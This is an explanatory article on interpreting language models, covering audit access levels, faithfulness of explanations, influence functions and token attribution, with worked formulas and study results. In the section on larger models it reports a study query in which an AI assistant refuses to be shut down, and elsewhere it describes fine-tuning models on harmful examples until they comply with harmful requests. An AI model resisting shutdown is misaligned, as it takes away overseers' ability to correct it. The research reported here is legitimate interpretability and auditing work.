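# Black-box and gradient-based explanations of language models, and the limits of local explanations

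## What auditors can see and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a program that continues text. The large ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini contain billions of numerical settings tuned by an automatic training procedure, and nobody can read those settings as a list of reasons. Researchers have therefore built methods for explaining what a model does. Gradient-based methods use the settings to calculate how the output depends on them or on the prompt. Black-box methods change the prompt and compare the replies, without using the settings. Much of this work produces local explanations, which account for one output on one input. An auditor (a regulator, a researcher, or a firm that checks a system for someone else) usually also wants to know how the model responds to other people's prompts.

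### A denied mortgage

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 American mortgage applications that real lenders had denied. All the applications came from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The model approved or denied each version and, for each denial, chose from the nine standard reason codes that lenders report. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications after the neighbourhood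 was changed.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a finance-adapted model, also gave reasons for denial that had no basis in the prompt. Among applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that it denied in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the moved copies, although neither version of the prompt contained credit information. Regulation B, which implements US equal-credit law, requires lenders to give the specific and principal reasons for a denial, so an invented reason matters legally.

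This finding may not hold for language models in general. The four models are small, and the prompts lacked the credit scores and savings that a real underwriter would see, which may have pushed the models to rely on the neighbourhood. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer and more capable models on hiring, lending and medical triage files that differed only in the applicant's name, and none of its 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. A name is a weaker signal than a stated percentage of minority residents, so both results can be right. In the same study, a candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as, or more than, any demographic contrast did.

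A rejected applicant, or an auditor acting for her, might ask:

- Which words of the application mattered? Token attribution answers with a score for each piece of the prompt.
- Which training data mattered? Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a training example had counted for slightly more or less.
- What would change the answer? The auditor edits one feature of the prompt and looks, which is a counterfactual prompt edit.
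- How often does this happen? That takes a behavioural test over many applications.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. For example, an auditor who knows that the word "Bronx" influenced one denial still doesn't know the denial rate for the Bronx.

### Tokens, loss and gradients

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding tokens. The fixed numbers that govern the mixing are the weights. The numbers that arise along the way on a particular prompt are the activations. At the end the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

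pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had a model make mortgage decisions with every token blocked except A for approve and B for deny. They took the difference between the two logits as the model's confidence. With only two options, this difference determines both probabilities. If A leads by 2, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If A leads by 0.02, its probability is barely above one half, yet someone who sees only the most probable reply reads "approve" in both cases.

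Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In the example above, where A has probability 0.88, the loss is about 0.13 if the correct token is A and about 2.13 if it is B. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a huge body of text.

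Backpropagation computes which way to adjust the weights. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass compute all the billions of rates. In the two-token example, with A correct, the rate for A's logit is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so raising that logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 0.01.

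With the weights fixed, an auditor can compute the gradient of an output with respect to the prompt's embeddings, which shows which tokens the output is most sensitive to. This is the basis of gradient attribution. Influence functions use gradients with respect to the weights, one for a training example and one for the output under study, to estimate how far learning the example pushed the model towards the output. Gradients describe the effects of very small changes, and deleting a word or a training document is a larger change, which is one reason researchers check these scores against actual deletions.

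### Four levels of access

What an auditor can compute depends on what the developer shares. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) extended them to AI, adding a category for documents and data.

- With black-box access the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, which is also, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the position of an ordinary ChatGPT user. It suffices for test suites, hand-written attacks and prompt edits. It also suffices for LIME and sampled SHAP, two attribution methods that score words by altering or removing them and recording what happens.
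- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, most often the probabilities of the output tokens. One query then gives a number that a black-box auditor would have to estimate from many repeated replies.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further. Gradient attribution needs this, and so do most tools that read a model's internal states.
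- Outside-the-box access means training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. By itself it does not let the auditor run the model at all, but it can trace a fault to a dataset or a design decision.

Influence functions require both gradients and the training examples whose influence they estimate. If a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data private, an outsider can compute gradient attributions for any prompt but cannot search the real training set for the source of an answer.

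These labels are not yet standardized, and the differences can mislead readers. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for the records of a deployed system, such as logs, system prompts and traces of the tools an agent called, rather than for token probabilities, and it puts training data under white-box. Readers therefore have to check whether a "grey-box audit" relied on token probabilities or on server logs.

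Deeper access to a model helps auditors more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ranked levels of access from the reply text, through word probabilities, to the hidden layers. In their experiments, deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who falsified a model's answers, but extra queries and computing power helped more with measuring a gap between two groups.

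### Access is not scope

A local explanation covers one output on one input, while a global explanation covers behaviour across a range of inputs. A method that examines a model's internals may still provide only a local explanation.

| Method | Access needed | Scope of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | White-box | Local |
| Influence functions | White-box, plus training examples | Local |
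| LIME, sampled SHAP | Black-box | Local |
| One counterfactual prompt edit | Black-box | Local |
| Test suite, or prompt edits in bulk | Black-box | Broad, over the kinds of input tested |
| Average difference in activations between two sets of prompts | White-box | Broad, over the kinds of input tested |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, draw up a similar grid for about two dozen methods, with an extra tier for explanations of one output class. They file gradient attribution, influence functions, LIME and SHAP all under local. (They also note that LIME draws on a dataset, a small qualification to calling it black-box.)

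The access column describes what a method uses, which may be less than what the auditor has. Agarwal and colleagues ran all four models on their own university's cluster and had the weights, but chose to do a black-box study using only the replies. The study is also broad, because they repeated a local operation, a single edit to a prompt, thousands of times. Its results cover only applications of that type, from five states, in one prompt format.

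Tripathy and Buckmann provide an example for the last row. They built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name is more common among Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but inside Gemma-3-12B the average difference in activations between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Adding that difference back in at sensitive middle layers flipped nearly all decisions of one kind. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the internal difference matters even though applicants encounter only the outputs, because automated rewording of the prompt or very light fine-tuning could produce biased decisions, a vulnerability that no test of the original outputs would have revealed.

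### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program actually reached the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

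Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human approval is not a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise the true reasons would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights reflected its reasons. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

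The most practical way so far for an auditor to measure the quality of an explanation is counterfactual simulatability, or how well the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to explanations in ordinary language. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the observer expects it to say that penguins can fly too, and can check by asking it. When GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that Moroccans seldom eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

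Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which an observer correctly infers the model's answer from the explanation, excluding questions on which the explanation has no bearing. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the related questions, so an explanation scores higher when it applies to more varied questions. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations people like may not make them more precise.

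Precision has a weakness: an observer might have guessed right without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare an observer's accuracy with and without it and divide the gain by the room for improvement:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% scores 0.3, because it is a gain of 0.06 out of a possible 0.20. Across 18 models, with other language models as the observers, the models' own explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The explanations therefore help, but between 5% and 15% of them misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, on the stated principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve into four men to save four women when the sexes were swapped.

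The measure differs from faithfulness, which matters when comparing methods. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had an observer model predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Naming the most important word of the passage raised or lowered the observer's accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Naming the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points, and the model's step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24. But Llama's reasoning, which added 24 points when the observer predicted Llama, still added 18 on average when it predicted the other two models. Much of the gain evidently came from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the question, rather than about Llama. The test also puts single-word explanations at a disadvantage, since the second question was just another one about the same passage.

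Simulatability works best when the explanation names something that an auditor can change. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 replies, and they traced the error to two parameters with the misleading names "max" and "min". That explanation predicts that renaming the parameters should make the error less common, and with the names "a" and "b" it appeared in one of 30 replies. The mortgage codes do worse by this standard. An applicant told she was denied for her credit history would expect her address to be irrelevant to that reason, but in the Georgia applications, how often the model gave that reason changed with the neighbourhood.

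An explanation that names training data implies a prediction about how a model that never saw those examples would behave. Editing the prompt cannot test this prediction, and the direct way to check it is to train such a model.

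## Retraining experiments: tracing an output to training data

In leave-one-out retraining, a developer deletes one document from the training data, trains the model again from scratch and compares the two models' answers to find out what the document contributed. This takes one training run per document, which is impractical for a corpus of millions. Influence functions instead use the gradients of a single trained model to estimate how the answer would change. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a fitted result, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

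### The derivation

Write L(z, θ) for the loss of a model with weights θ on a training example z. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The best weights become

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

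(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the gradient from one example into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves little and smaller where it curves sharply.

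The last step goes from the weights to the output under study, called the query and written q. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ dθ/dε. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimate for a deletion:

predicted change in L(q) = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means that deleting z would raise the loss on the query and so make that output less likely.

The estimate can be checked on a model with a single weight θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of (θ − x)²/2 for each point x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4, and its second derivative is 1, so H = 1. The gradient for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Deleting that point corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives an estimated fall in θ of 1.5, from 4 to 2.5, whereas refitting to the remaining points gives their mean, 2.

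The error is worse for the loss. If the query is 3, its loss is 0.5 both when θ is 4 and when θ is 2, because both are one unit away. The query's gradient at 4 is 1, so the influence estimate is a fall of 1.5, from 0.5 to −1, which is impossible for a squared loss. The formula uses two linear approximations, one for how θ changes with the point's weight and one for how the loss changes with θ, but both relationships are curved. The approximation of θ is accurate for small changes in weight. If the point 10 keeps 99% of its weight, the true fit is 3.98496 and the estimate is 3.985.

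One document in a large corpus carries much less weight than one point in four, so this error may be small for a single deletion. It can become large again when an auditor adds up the scores of a large group of documents.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has 10¹⁶ entries, making it too large to store or invert. It also may not have an inverse. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, which leaves the loss flat in some directions, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore replace H with something simpler. They often also add a small constant λ to its diagonal so that they can invert it, which is known as damping.

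Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three replacements:

- GradSim, short for gradient similarity, leaves the curvature out. A training example scores high if its gradient points the same way as the query's. This is by far the cheapest option.
- TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, uses one pass over the data to find the directions that dominate the gradients, and gives those directions less weight.
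- K-FAC approximates the curvature itself. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two small ones, computed from the layer's inputs and from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix would have about 348 billion entries, while the two factors have about 1.2 million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the strength of the curvature along each axis, at the cost of another pass over the data.

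Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients and divided each by its length, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not top every list. After this division, the score still ranks the examples, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

### Paired models, with and without a property

Documents with high influence scores often look relevant, but that is weak evidence of influence because a reader can find some connection between almost any two texts. To test attribution methods against a checkable answer, Sindlinger and colleagues picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on the full corpus and another only on the sentences without that property. If only the first model gets the property right, the removed sentences probably taught it the property, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences at the top.

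The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each grammar item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main score for a training sentence was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Precision was the share of the ten top-ranked training sentences that had the property.

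The comparison method was BM25, a standard keyword search formula that involves no model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Property | Example | Best precision of an influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% | Worse |
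| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, trained on Common Corpus (openly licensed text) | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, trained on Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Worse |

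K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Using curvature seems worth the extra computation, though even the best method missed most of the relevant sentences in some rows.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives reflects only keyword matching. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves a search for "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts, because "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France", which returns every sentence about France.

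The results on facts are based on less evidence than those on grammar. Removing the sentences that mention a fact lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in the second were known to the full model but not to the model trained without those sentences. Removal sometimes improved accuracy. For example, removing "Warsaw" from the corpus eliminated a competing answer to "Prague" when the model had to name the Czech capital. Facts are evidently harder to remove from a corpus than grammatical patterns, which may explain part of the low precision.

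Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still partly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mostly consisted of sentences that mentioned just one of the two names (66%), while 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the division by gradient length, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text. An auditor who treated such a top ten as a list of sources would mostly find text that doesn't state the fact, such as sentences about Paris that never call it a capital.

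The ranking worked poorly for reflexives and for words like "anymore" without subtracting the incorrect sentence. In a mortgage case, the obvious alternative to "deny" is "approve", but for a paragraph of free text it is much less clear what the auditor should subtract.

### Deleting the influential sentences

A training sentence can have the right property even if the model didn't need it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore deleted influential sentences and retrained the models. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models of about 67 million weights each, trained on Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained a new model without them, using the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on sentence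 pairs not used in the selection.

For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell further than after deleting 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell less after deleting the top 60,000 BM25 results. For the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison, it also fell less after deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself.

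The drop in accuracy was also specific to each pattern. Deleting the sentences that were influential for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting those chosen for another pattern lowered it by 0.3. This difference could not have arisen if the chosen sentences were only useful in general.

This is the best evidence so far that influence functions find text that language models depend on, and it explains why a good search result can be a poor attribution. BM25 finds sentences that share words with the query, but the model may have learned more from sentences that share its structure. But accuracy fell most on patterns that the models had hardly learned; on one of them, it was only 31% before any deletion. The models are also tiny, and the deletions came in blocks of 60,000, so the results do not show that any single sentence's score is accurate.

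### Larger models

Such experiments are impractical on a model with billions of weights, because each test requires a new training run. Studies of larger models have mostly relied on reading the documents ranked as most influential. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion weights, up from the previous record of 300 million. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that its crew cannot stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics.

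Grosse and colleagues found this shift from shared words to shared themes in several areas, including mathematics and programming. They also found that a training passage had noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero. Influence was also spread over many passages, so even the ten most influential would leave much of an output unexplained.

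In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the same technique to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The larger model got more obscure questions, so model size probably doesn't explain the gap. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to do the calculation, for example with code that computes the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to matter for every question of one type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not looking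 up answers.

They also ran a small-scale retraining check. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on reasoning and reading tasks, then repeated the fine-tuning without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or documents chosen by gradient similarity.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples until the models complied with harmful requests, then tested whether influence functions would trace this behavior to the harmful examples. They used a method called LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian in many small steps. When half of the examples were harmful, LiSSA ranked a harmful one as the most influential 95% of the time on Llama. When 8% were harmful,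 it did so 0.3% of the time on Llama and 21.2% on Mistral, compared with 8% for a random pick. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query with those on each training example, succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence, because a change in the weights need not change behaviour. Their evidence for approximation error is good. LiSSA and plain gradient similarity gave almost the same results, which suggests that the damped Hessian contributed almost nothing. This counts against the fast approximations they tested, which did not include EK-FAC. On convergence, they found that the accuracy of influence functions fluctuated during fine-tuning, while the comparison of activations stayed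 reliable.

Their objection to the definition is less convincing, because the influence formula accounts for the direction in which the weights move. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's weights by the same distance, yet 0.5% of harmful requests succeeded in one case and 91% in the other, so distance is a poor guide to behaviour. But the formula multiplies the movement of the weights by the query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can receive very different scores.

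### The finished model and the model never trained

A more basic problem is that even perfectly calculated influence estimates can differ from the results of actual retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided this gap into five sources of error. Most of the gap came from assuming that training ends at a single best set of weights. Neural networks have no such unique optimum, and training usually stops early.

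Bae and colleagues showed that the damped formula is still a good estimate of something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the weights of the finished model, and give example z some extra weight ε. The new weights are

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ D(outputᵢ(θ), outputᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output departs from a linear approximation made at the old output. For the squared loss in the example of the four numbers, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on its training data, and the last term penalises moving the weights. Subject to these penalties, the model adjusts to z a little more or a little less. When researchers replace the Hessian with a damped version that ignores the curvature of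 the network itself, as K-FAC does, they approximate the response to this problem. *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats that the damped version matches this response exactly before further approximations are made.

The difference matters to an auditor when, for example, a publisher wants to know whether a model would still give a certain answer if the developer had never used a certain book. The question is about a model trained without the book, which does not exist. Influence functions describe how the existing model, which has already learned from the book, would change if the book's weight in the training data changed slightly. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new internal circuit. They found that EK-FAC matched Bae's response function well, but left open how closely that function follows real training.

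Leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues note that its results depend heavily on the random choices in each training run, and that it can miss the effects of groups of documents. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively.

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) gets closer to retraining by computing gradients through the whole training run. For a given query, it calculates the metagradient, which contains a rate for each training example. The rate is how fast the query's result would change if that example had counted slightly more throughout training. To predict the effect of deleting a group of examples, the method adds up their rates and reverses the sign. The predictions are close to exact on standard tests.

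The calculation has to replay the training run for each new query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients of many queries together. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports metagradients for models of up to 2 billion weights, with training procedures modified so that the gradients would predict well. An auditor who arrives after an ordinary training run cannot count on those modifications. *MAGIC* also still uses a linear approximation. If 10 were deleted from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would predict a mean of 2.5 instead of the correct 2, just as an influence function does, because the error in this example comes from the size of the deletion.

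Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian in a different way. They let the weights wander randomly near their final values and record the loss on each training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the query. Formally, the influence is the negative of their covariance:

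influence of z on q = −Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

This version has a minus sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to z, and adding weight to a supporting example lowers the query's loss.

To test the method, Kreer and colleagues trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and measured how well the predicted losses correlated with the real ones. Their method did as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long. On a language model with 14 million weights, it did worse than EK-FAC. It was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models they timed, but they did not check those results by retraining, which would have taken too much compute. The method deals with the missing inverse but does not fully answer Bae's objection, because it too explores only weights close to those of the finished model.

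In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influential examples can be used to change a model even if deleting them does little. They tested whether four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters would decline to answer an unanswerable question. They selected the 2.5% of the fine-tuning data with the highest influence scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. One high-scoring example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a polite refusal. In separate runs, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

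Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or doubling the high-scoring examples, but these effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as attempts to answer made them decline less often. Both shifts were considerably larger than those from rewriting random examples. The pattern was similar for harmful requests. OLMo2-7B originally scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a standard safety test. Deleting the high-scoring examples lowered its score to 0.83, while rewriting their answers to comply with the requests lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.63.

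Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the original scores. It does suggest that the ranking finds parts of the training data that are relevant to a behaviour. A developer could use the ranking to decide what to fix, but it would not show an auditor that those examples caused the behaviour, since models trained without them behaved much the same.

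### Requirements for an audit, and text search as an alternative

White-box access to the finished model may not be enough to calculate influence, because most public chatbots were fine-tuned after their initial training, or pretraining. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, trace a fine-tuned model's output back to its pretraining data with a formula that contains two inverse Hessians, one for each stage. This method traced facts better than the single-stage version, but it needs the weights from before fine-tuning as well as the final ones. Ruis and colleagues simplified the calculation by ignoring the fine-tuning data. They used the fine-tuned models to write the answers and the original models to compute the documents' gradients. An auditor investigating why a chatbot refuses certain requests could hardly ignore the fine-tuning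 data, because developers often teach refusals at that stage.

Even an auditor who has the training documents needs a lot of computing time to score them. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking the full pretraining data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. They processed all their queries in one pass over a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, and memory limited them to about 80 queries. A document outside the sample gets no score, however important it was. The experiments on small models in *Under the Influence* took 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs.

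Keyword search is much cheaper and needs no weights or gradients. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyurek and colleagues scored a training text z against a query q with this version of BM25:

score(z, q) = Σₜ log((N + 1)/Nₜ) × [(k₁ + 1)f / (k₁(1 − b + b·ℓ/ℓ̄) + f) + 1]

The sum runs over the words t of the query. N is the number of training texts, Nₜ is the number that contain t, f is how often t occurs in z, and ℓ/ℓ̄ is the length of z relative to the average. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. In a corpus of a million texts, a word that appears in ten of them gets a weight of 11.5, and a word that appears in half of them gets 0.7. An unusual surname in a query therefore counts for far more than "capital" or "born".

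Keyword search is simple, but few methods are better at finding texts that state a fact. Akyurek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it had not known and found that BM25, a keyword-search method, located the relevant examples better than a gradient-based method or a comparison of embeddings. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also outperformed TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a given fact. Keyword search is therefore a sensible first step for an auditor checking whether a false claim about a person was in the training data.

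Text search can also reduce the number of passages that influence functions have to score. Grosse and colleagues filtered some of their candidate passages by shared words, and Bao and colleagues selected theirs by similarity of meaning. Filtering saves most of the computation, but it may discard documents that only an influence function would have found. The scene with Hal, for example, shares few words with the assistant's reply. In Dai's experiments, the sentences whose removal did so much damage were only about half as similar to the test sentences as the top search results were, as measured by BM25.

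A search result also shows only that the developer's corpus contained the text. An influence score is supposed to indicate whether the model would have answered differently without that text, which no one can yet determine by retraining a model of commercial size.

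## Deletion experiments: scoring the words of a prompt

Researchers can test explanations that point to the prompt far more often than explanations that point to the training data. Deleting a word from a prompt takes only one more query, while deleting a training document means training a new model. Token attribution methods are either gradient methods, which need white-box access, or query-only methods such as LIME and SHAP.

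Each of these methods explains a single number. For a mortgage decision, it could be the logit of "deny" minus the logit of "approve". We write f(x) for this number, where x is a prompt with d tokens, x₁ to x_d.

### Gradient methods

The simplest score is the gradient itself. Since an embedding is a list of numbers, the gradient for a token is a list too, and researchers often report its length:

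scoreᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

A length has no sign, so it cannot show whether the word counted for or against the output. Gradient times input can, because it multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way down. It rarely does. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient at S points between a reference input x′, such as an embedding of zeros, and the real prompt:

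scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/S) Σₛ ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + (s/S)(x − x′)

With enough points, the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real prompt and its output on the reference input.

Relevance propagation starts from the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it receives part of j's relevance R:

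Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

A unit that supplied 30% of the signal gets 30% of the credit. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and use special rules for the attention layers.

### Query-only methods

Leave-one-out deletion removes one word at a time and records the change:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the results. Let zᵢ be 1 if a version of the prompt contains word i and 0 if it does not. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

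Σ π(z) (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d − f(z))² + penalty

The sum runs over the altered prompts, and the factor π(z) usually makes those closer to the original count for more. The penalty keeps the weights small, and the fitted weights are the scores.

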